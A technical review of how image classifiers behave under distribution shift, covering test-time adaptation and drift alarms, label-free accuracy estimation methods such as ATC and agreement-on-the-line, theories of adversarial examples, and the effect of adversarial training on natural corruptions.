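The monitor computes a lower bound on the model's error rate by flagging predictions whose highest class probability is below a threshold. Suppose it flags 40% of the new inputs, and 5% of the source inputs were flagged even though the model classified them correctly. The error rate on the new data is then at least about 35%, provided that wrongly flagged predictions do not become much more common there. After each update, the monitor resets the threshold using 1,000 labelled source images. Estimating accuracy itself without labels is a related but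 separate problem.

The alarm's settings limited the chance of any false alarm over the whole stream to 20%. On the strongest ImageNet-C noise, it went off within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods tested. It did not go off on clean images, or on satellite images where the model's error rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected a collapse that Schirmer and colleagues caused on purpose with a high learning rate. This probably worked because a collapsed model also misclassifies the labelled source images, which changes the threshold.

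The alarm can be slow because it tracks the average error since the start. Suppose the error is 20% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%. The average needs another 200 batches to reach 25%, and the statistical margin adds further delay. Schirmer and colleagues also note that checking the assumption about flagged predictions requires labels. For methods that adapt only the last layer, they found confidence too weak a signal and used the distance to typical features of each class instead.

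### What this means for vision-language models

Web-scale training may already provide much of what adaptation adds. For a network trained only on ImageNet, Schneider and colleagues' new statistics lowered the mean corruption error from 66.6% to 56.7%. For the same design pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. These classifiers predate CLIP, so they are only indirect evidence about current vision-language models, which still lose accuracy on some corruptions.

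These models are also harder to adapt. Most process images with transformers that normalise each input separately, so they have no batch statistics to recompute. A public service receives unrelated pictures from many users, much like the shuffled corruptions on which new statistics did not help. An update prompted by one user's pictures would also change the answers that others get. Entropy is harder to interpret for a written answer than for a class label, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

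MEMO adapts the model to a single image and then resets it, which avoids mixing data from different users. It makes several altered copies of the image, averages the model's predictions on them and updates the model to minimise the entropy of that average. MEMO suits isolated requests better than TENT does, but it needs extra computation for every image, and because of the reset, adapting to one request can't help with the next.

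## Can a model's accuracy on new data be estimated without labels?

Accuracy can be estimated without labels for many shifts, but only under an assumption that unlabelled data cannot confirm. Methods that use a model's confidence, or how often several models agree, often come within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on corrupted or re-collected images. They do worst when models rely on a misleading cue, because the models are then wrong with high confidence and tend to make the same mistakes.

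A hospital that buys an image classifier has many scans of its own but few confirmed diagnoses to check the classifier's answers against. Collecting new labels is slow and expensive, especially if the data keep changing, and alarms that detect drift in the inputs don't measure the model's current accuracy. With a good estimate of that accuracy, staff could use the model where it does well and have people check its answers elsewhere.

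### Same inputs, different accuracy

Suppose, with invented figures, that a blood marker is high in 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people, and that half the people in the source data are ill. A model that calls everyone with a high reading ill is right 80% of the time. At a new clinic, 36% of readings are high, down from 60%, and nobody knows who is ill. Two explanations fit:

- Label shift: only 10% of the clinic's patients are ill, and the marker behaves as before. The model's accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.
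- Covariate shift: the chance of illness at each reading is the same as before, 75% for a high reading and 12.5% for a low one. The model's accuracy is 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.

The readings and the model's answers are identical in the two cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both, and it will be wrong in at least one. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that even with perfect knowledge of the source data and the target inputs, nobody can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless some assumption about the shift fixes P(y∣x) in the target. Most methods assume that P(y∣x) has not changed, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

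### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. If a model is 80% confident on average and its confidence matches its accuracy, about 80% of its answers are right. Networks are usually overconfident on unfamiliar data, so this estimate tends to be too high.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, needs a confidence score only to separate likely errors from likely successes:

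1. Run the model on labelled source examples that it did not train on, and record its error rate and its confidence on each example.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of examples with lower confidence equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled target data. The share of examples below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

If a model is right on 90% of 1,000 source images, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) sets its threshold so that 100 of the 1,000 confidences fall below it. If 25% of the confidences on new data fall below that threshold, ATC predicts an accuracy of 75%.

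The model classifies some images below the threshold correctly and some above it incorrectly. ATC's estimate is exact when these two groups are the same size, so the method assumes that they are still the same size on the new data.

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. Before computing these gaps, Garg and colleagues rescaled each network's confidence to match its accuracy on source data. The middle method estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which two networks trained with different random seeds disagree.

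| Shift | Average confidence | Two networks' disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, simulated corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the networks were trained to recognize broad categories from some subtypes and tested on others. ATC was still the best method there, but its error of 11 to 18 points is too large for many decisions.

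Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple classifier that uses one core feature and one spurious feature. ATC estimates its accuracy correctly no matter how often the spurious feature points to the wrong label. All the low-confidence inputs are ones where the two features conflict, so if these become twice as common, the number of errors and the number of confidences below the threshold both double. ATC overestimates accuracy if the core feature becomes weaker in the new data, for example because the clearest cases disappear.

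### Agreement on the line

Two networks agree on an input if they give it the same label, right or wrong, so agreement can be measured without knowing the correct labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted the agreement of many pairs of networks on new data against their agreement on familiar data, using a probit scale. When the networks' accuracies fell on a line on this scale, their agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

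| Shifted data | Accuracy line (slope, intercept) | Agreement line (slope, intercept) | R² of agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.83, −0.23 | 0.87, −0.24 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.84, −0.23 | 1.00 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.95, −0.12 | 1.00 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.42 |
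| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.23 |

Developers can therefore fit the agreement line without labels and use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 95% of ID images and 88% of OOD images, and another pair agrees on 85% and 74%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.87 and an intercept of about −0.26. A network with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28, so its predicted OOD probit value is 0.87 × 1.28 − 0.26 ≈ 0.85, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%. In practice, developers fit the line to every available pair of networks.

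A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others, and needs at least three networks. Its average error was 1.3 points on the satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2, where ATC's was 1.1. On the camera traps and tumour slides, its average error was about 5 points, compared with about 12 for ATC.

The method assumes that the agreement line matches the accuracy line. Developers can check without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line, which gives them some warning of failure, but they need labels to check that the two lines match. The match has been observed in neural networks but not proven. For random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, the two lines had different slopes and intercepts.

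A developer with only one network can compare copies saved at different stages of its training. Baek and colleagues estimated accuracy this way with an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNet-V2.

### Adaptation makes the line more reliable

Test-time adaptation can restore the linear trend where it was missing. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested seven adaptation methods on nine shifts. On tumour slides, TENT raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. The error of agreement-based accuracy estimates on these slides fell from 12.9 points without adaptation to 1.4 with the best method. The unadapted error is higher than in the earlier work, which used a different collection of networks. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the error fell from 10.8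 points to 2.3.

In theory, Gaussian noise breaks the linear relationship between accuracy on clean and noisy images because it does more than rescale each class's features. Kim and colleagues compared the networks' internal features on clean and noisy images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same. After adaptation, the similarity rose from 0.69 to 0.99 for the class averages and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the pattern of spread. The slope predicted from the amount of rescaling was 0.75, and the measured slope was 0.76.

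Adaptation can make accuracy predictable without making it high. On ImageNet images with shot noise, the adapted networks lay close to a line but still lost about 40 points of accuracy. Adapting only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged, gave a much weaker linear relationship, and networks without batch normalisation benefited less consistently.

A reliable line also helps developers choose an adaptation method's settings without labels for the new data, by picking the version with the best ID accuracy. On the tumour slides, the version chosen this way was within 0.6 points of the best available one on average, while those chosen by two other label-free methods fell short by 8.0 and 23.5 points. The approach worked less well for choosing the learning rate on ImageNet-C, where it fell short by 9.7 points.

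### A bound from disagreement

An estimate that is right on average can still be dangerously high for one hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore looked for an upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data as much as possible. The critic is a simple linear classifier on top of the model's own features or outputs. With high probability,

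target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + sampling term

Suppose the model's source error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source images and 25% of target images. The first two terms add up to 8 + (25 − 3) = 30%. With 5,000 source and 5,000 target images and a 1% chance that the bound fails, the sampling term adds about 5 points. The model's error on the target data should therefore be at most about 35%, which means its accuracy should be at least about 65%.

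Replacing the critic with the true labels would make the formula exact apart from sampling error. The bound therefore assumes that the critic's extra disagreement on the target is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because the critic is trained to make the model appear inaccurate, whereas the true labels are not chosen for that purpose.

In their tests, which here exclude models trained by domain-adversarial methods, the true error stayed within the bound in 98.9% of cases. ATC underestimated the error in 70.0% of cases, whereas an unbiased estimate would do so about half the time, and it overestimated accuracy by more as the true accuracy fell. But the bound was less precise, missing the true error by 15.0 points on average, compared with 6.7 for ATC. For models trained by domain-adversarial methods, the true error stayed within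 the bound in 75% of cases. These methods make features look alike in both settings, so a critic that uses those features has trouble treating the two differently, even when the model is wrong on the target.

The guarantee also depends on finding a strong critic. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that with more than two classes, the loss Rosenfeld and Garg use to train the critic can fail to find the largest disagreement, which makes the bound too low. Their corrected loss found the most disagreement of any loss compared in almost 80% of 130 cases. With either loss, the bound still failed more often than the user allowed when the allowed failure rate was very small.

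### Where the estimates fail

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A value of 1 means the method puts the models in the right order, and a negative value means it tends to put worse models first. The last column gives the number of methods with a correlation above 0.7.

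| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
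| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

A high rank correlation helps a developer choose between models, but it does not show that the estimated accuracies are correct. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a rank correlation of 1.

The last three rows give results on the group for which a spurious cue is most misleading, such as blond men in CelebA. Yu and colleagues observe that ordinary models tend to label these men "not blond" with high confidence. In an invented example, a model mislabels 600 of 1,000 blond men, and 500 of those errors score above ATC's threshold. The other 100 errors fall below it, along with 50 correct answers. ATC counts all 150 answers below the threshold as errors, so it predicts 85% accuracy when the actual figure is 40%. Checking whether several networks agree may not help, because networks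 that learned the same cue make the same mistakes.

These groups are small (180 images for CelebA) and each contains a single class, which could also make estimation harder. To test whether having a single class explains the difficulty, Yu and colleagues ran five of the methods on one category at a time from PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. ATC's correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, and the agreement method's from 0.68 to 0.92. Having a single class was therefore not enough to make these methods fail, which supports the explanation based on spurious cues.

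A change in label proportions may explain why another method, confidence optimal transport, failed on Waterbirds, where its correlation was −0.96. The method estimates error from the distance between a model's predictions on new data and the label proportions in the source data, so it assumes that those proportions stay about the same. In a group made up entirely of waterbirds, a perfect model would predict only waterbirds and get a higher estimated error than a poor model. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses a similar comparison with the training labels. Most of its estimates were within 10 points of the true error rate, but it relies on the same assumption.

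### Information from outside the model

One remedy is to use a second model trained on different data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mixes the tested model's predictions with CLIP's, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measures how well the tested model matches the mixture. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points over 18 test settings, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for a version of confidence optimal transport. CLIP helped most on natural variants of CIFAR-10, where the error was 2.1 points and ATC's was at least 12. On handwritten digits the error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised the average error only to 8.1, so much of the method's accuracy does not come from CLIP.

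Another approach learns from earlier shifts for which labels are now available. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a predictor on past datasets, pairing a description of each shift with the model's measured accuracy. This assumes that the next shift will resemble earlier ones. Garg and colleagues tested a simpler version, which corrected a confidence-based estimate using labelled data from familiar subtypes of living things. On new subtypes, the correction reduced the estimate's error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without such a correction.

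Labelling a small random sample of the new data avoids the assumptions that label-free estimates rely on. If the true accuracy is 80%, 100 labels give an estimate with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and 400 labels give one of 2 points, whatever the shift. This works when labels can be collected on request, as when a hospital asks radiologists to read 100 scans, but a bank can't find out early which borrowers will default next year.

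## Do adversarial examples and natural failures have a common cause?

Adversarial examples and natural failures share a cause when the natural failure comes from random noise. A network that misclassifies even 1% of the noisy copies of an image usually has errors very close to the clean image, where an attacker can find them. For other natural shifts, the evidence points mostly to separate causes. Attackers exploit inputs that no camera would produce, and faint patterns that may still predict the label well after a natural shift, such as a move to a new hospital. In one experiment, a network lost almost no accuracy on a new family of images, but changes that were hard to see cut its accuracy from 99% to 13%.

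### How errors in noise imply nearby errors

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates robustness to noise and robustness to attack through a classifier's error set E, the set of all inputs the classifier gets wrong. For an image x, the error rate in noise, μ, is the share of noisy copies of x that fall in E. An attacker who may change x by at most ε in the ℓ₂ norm can succeed only if the distance d from x to the nearest point of E is at most ε.

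Suppose the classifier is linear. Its decision boundary is then flat, and E is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a plane. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Whether a noisy copy crosses the plane depends only on how far it moves straight towards the plane. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so this movement is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The copy is an error if that number exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of t, then

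μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image x (μ = 0.01) at σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, then Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 from x. The typical distance from x to a noisy copy is σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, this distance is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. With only three pixel values, it would be about 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. In high dimensions, nearly all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the classifier's output, but an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does.

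Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, the network classified 0.1% of copies of a panda photograph with noise of σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, a distance that could not have been predicted from the poodle rate alone.

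### A limit that holds for every classifier

Among all error sets with the same error rate in Gaussian noise, a half-space, which has a flat boundary, has the fewest noisy images near it. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s. So if a network's error rate in noise is μ (below one half), at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error set E. The five networks that Ford and colleagues compared with this limit were already close to it, so their errors could move much further from the noisy images only if the networks made fewer mistakes in noise.

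The inequality applies to noisy images. For clean images, the evidence for the link is the observed match with the linear formula, and the link can fail. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resists small changes, but in Gaussian noise it scored 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier work suggests that this network learned to turn each pixel black or white, which blocks small changes without making the network more accurate in noise.

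The argument also does not cover shifts that do not resemble noise. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five severities, for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one trained with mild Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1).

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
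| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Both methods helped greatly with noise and glass blur but considerably hurt performance on fog and altered contrast. Fog changes all the pixels of an image together, so the result for independent noise does not apply to it. The image changes caused by a new hospital's stain or scanner are probably more like fog and altered contrast than like noise.

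Other theorists have used high-dimensional geometry to argue that adversarial examples are inevitable, assuming that each class is spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. The share of the space that a class occupies fell exponentially as the number of pixels grew. One of the best-known proofs gives a bound that depends on the highest density of a class, and when a class is this tightly packed, its density is so high that the bound guarantees nothing. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution, needing a smaller average change per pixel. The number of dimensions therefore matters in practice, but the paper does not establish whether the reason lies in the images or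 in the design of the networks.

### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right class.
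- f is robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed change for each input, so that the average of the minimum of y·f(x + δ) is still above zero.

A feature is non-robust if it is useful for classification but an attacker can make it useless or misleading. In an invented example, each of an image's 3,072 pixel values is on average 0.01 above a baseline in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent random variation (standard deviation 0.2). Nobody would notice this difference. But the average over all pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√3072, or 0.0036, so whether it is above or below the baseline gives the right class 99.7% of the time. An attacker with the common budget of 8/255, about 0.03 per pixel, can move the average to the wrong side in practically every picture.

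Ordinary training does not distinguish between such a feature and a visible one. To test whether networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a wrong class for every training image, and alter the image slightly so that the network assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the altered image with the wrong class. To a person, a picture of a dog now carries the label "cat".
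4. Train a new network on these images and labels only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same wrong class for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet, not the set of renditions called ImageNet-R.) The last row is the strongest evidence. If dogs in the training data are always labelled "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like would misclassify every ordinary dog. The new network was right on 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images, where guessing scores 10%, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and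 got 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10. The result also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same non-robust features.

Models learn both non-robust features and shortcuts because ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label. A non-robust feature fails when an attacker changes it slightly, whereas a shortcut fails when the setting changes. A feature can have either weakness, both or neither, as these invented examples for a bird classifier show.

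| Feature | Survives a tiny attack | Predicts the label in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| The bird's outline | Yes | Yes |
| The lake behind the bird | Yes | No |
| A faint pattern in the feathers | No | Yes |
| A faint trace of the camera that took most of the waterbird pictures | No | No |

Adversarial examples and natural failures have a common cause only for features like the one in the last row. Ilyas and colleagues tested on images from the same source as the original training data, so their experiment does not show how many non-robust features would also fail at a new hospital or on a new camera.

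### Some attacks exploit quirks of one network

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes too. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many do. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points, and checked whether an attack on the original network also changed the average answer of the other four. If it did, the attack had probably altered features that all the networks learned from the data. If the average answer hardly changed, they called the attack an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploited a weakness specific to the original network.

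With perturbations of up to 3/255 on CIFAR-10, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs by the loosest definition, compared with 0.2% at the usual 8/255. Bugs were also fragile. Flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring the attacked images restored the correct label for 86% of those made to fool only one network, while 95% of standard attacked images kept the wrong label. Networks trained on relabelled bugs learned next to nothing about ordinary images, scoring 11.3% and 7.8%. The five networks have the same design and training procedure, so they may also have some blind spots in common that are unrelated to the data, and the true share of bugs could be higher.

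Another of the 2019 findings held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used, and found that ordinary training on these images gave a robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way kept 42.2% accuracy against attacks of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. But at 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, so filtering the data does not by itself determine what a network learns.

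### Errors that no real image would cause

Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers call this part the data manifold. If attacks work mainly by moving images off the manifold, adversarial and ordinary errors would occur on different kinds of input. This is hard to check with photographs because nobody can say exactly which pictures a camera could produce.

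*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) introduces Squiggles, a task in which a network must decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of numbers and works out the correct label. Changing the list slightly gives another genuine curve, so the researchers could move along the manifold and see how far each image was from the point where its true label changes. Their ResNet-34, trained on 66 million curves, classified 98.75% of new ones correctly.

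Most of the classifier's mistakes were on hard cases. Of the misclassified curves, 53% lay within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. Many of the misclassified curves had crossings that people would also struggle to see. By contrast, adversarial pixel changes with an ℓ₂ size of 0.15, which are very hard to spot, lowered accuracy to 12.86%, and the resulting errors were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary curves were.

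When Kindermans and Staats let the attacker change only the list of numbers, so that every attacked image was a genuine curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. This attack caused over 90% fewer errors than the pixel attack. The two attacks measure size differently, so the comparison is not exact, but even the most effective of nine attack sizes did little damage. Training on curves with Gaussian noise also prevented most errors, raising accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The noise extends the training data to the region around each curve, where the pixel attacks had caused errors.

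Squiggles also included a natural shift, in which a different formula draws simpler curves. The network scored 98.72% on these without further training, yet it had almost no resistance to small attacks. This shows that a network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without being fragile under natural shift. The two may still be linked on other data, since Squiggles has no misleading cues and almost unlimited training data. The protection from noise also weakened at higher resolution, and Ford and colleagues had seen much smaller benefits on photographs.

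Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined how much of image space a network assigns to a class. They started from random noise images and adjusted each until the network gave over 90% probability to a chosen class, such as "cat". On CIFAR-10, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real pictures of one class vary along about 10 to 20. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more accurate under attack. The dimension estimates may be somewhat too high, because the search began from noise that already varied in every direction. The correlation across networks also does not show which property causes the other.

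### Superposition

Salvatore and colleagues measured how large these regions are, but not how a network comes to have them. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In this picture, a layer of the network represents each feature i as a direction vᵢ and an input as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature. At most d directions can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so if there are more features than that, some must overlap. Reading off feature j then gives

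aⱼ + (the sum over all other features i of aᵢ times the overlap between vᵢ and vⱼ)

The second term, interference, is small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. An attacker who raises all of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature j were fully present. If a natural change instead raised or lowered each of them by 0.1 at random, most of the interference would cancel, typically leaving √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. As in the comparison with Gaussian noise, the attacker gains by making many small effects add up.

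Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks whose correct answers they could recompute after every attack. When the network had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attacks failed, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. When 30 classes had to share 10 dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their direction closely matched the one predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity 0.96). Networks with similar overlaps were also vulnerable to the same attacks. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on unrelated inputs, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced all the networks into the same arrangement.

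The match was weaker in image classifiers. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last stage before classification. When the ten classes shared two dimensions, the overlaps predicted how an attack on one class would affect the others (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Superposition is therefore enough to create adversarial examples but is not their only source.

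Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, increasing superposition increased vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a real image network, a ResNet-18. Sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity as a combination of a few separate features, worked better on adversarially trained versions of the network. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as clean images did. But nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a network of this kind, so the experiments could not show how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

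Superposition could connect the other explanations. Stevinson and colleagues expect that attacks exploiting interference will move images off the data manifold, because natural images do not activate features in the combinations these attacks use. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelled images in the 2019 experiment could teach a network to classify clean images because the attacks had activated mixtures of useful features.

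### Would fixing one failure fix the other?

If errors in noise and nearby errors come from the same error set, a remedy for either should help with the other, but not equally. In the linear formula with σ = 0.1, a hundredfold cut in the error rate in noise, from 1% to 0.01%, increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.37. Doubling the distance to 0.46 would cut the error rate in noise to about two in a million. Training against attacks should therefore greatly improve accuracy in noise, while training on noise should be only a modest defence against attacks. Developers can also easily check a defence by measuring accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues found that several published defences, which only made attacks harder to compute, did not improve it. None of this implies any benefit for fog, new cameras or new hospitals.

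If non-robust features are the cause, training against attacks discards them whether or not they would have worked in the new setting. Accuracy there would rise if the discarded features were also shortcuts and fall if they were reliable evidence. Teaching a network to ignore a shortcut, such as the lake behind a bird, would still leave the faint patterns in the feathers open to attack. Bugs seem to need a separate remedy. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its parameters change slightly. For attacks of size 3/255, the share of bugs among successful attacks fell from 40% to 16%, but the average change needed to alter the features that networks share stayed at 0.38 in the ℓ₂ norm, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

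If attacks succeed by leaving the data manifold, more and better real images should reduce natural errors without stopping attacks. CLIP fits this prediction, since its advantage on natural shifts came from its varied training data, yet earlier work had found it vulnerable to attack. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP matched closely to "a photo of a bedroom" varied along more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions. The result was about the same for images matched to a string of random letters.

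If superposition is the main cause, a robust network would have to represent fewer features than a non-robust one of the same size, because, as Gorton and Lewis point out, storing overlapping features lets a network behave like a much larger one. How well the robust network then handled data from a new hospital or camera would depend on which features were missing.

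## Does adversarial training help or hurt under natural shift?

Adversarial training helps when a natural change resembles many small random pixel errors, as noise and some kinds of blur do. It helps most with a perturbation budget much smaller than the usual one for defence. It lowers accuracy in fog and at low contrast, and it can make a network rely more on image backgrounds. Protection against attack also weakens under natural shift. Across 706 models, average accuracy under attack was 18 to 27 percentage points lower on shifted images than on images like those in training, depending on the dataset and the type of attack.

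### Why early reports disagreed

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted set of small photographs, but Rusak and colleagues found no benefit on ImageNet-C. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) pointed out that such studies had used published models, whose perturbation budgets had not been tuned for corrupted images. They trained their own networks with a range of budgets.

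Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18 classified about 74.6% of the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C correctly with ordinary training. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most one step, raised this to 82.7%, but the usual budget of 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%. Larger budgets reduce accuracy on uncorrupted images, and Kireev and colleagues attribute the drop on corrupted images to that loss.

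Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar peak. Their ResNet-18 did best on CIFAR-10-C with a budget of 2/255 (82.0%) and scored 75.5% with 8/255. Their ordinary network scored only 66.0%, so even 8/255 was a clear improvement. Whether 8/255 seems to help therefore depends partly on how well the ordinary network does, which may explain some of the disagreement.

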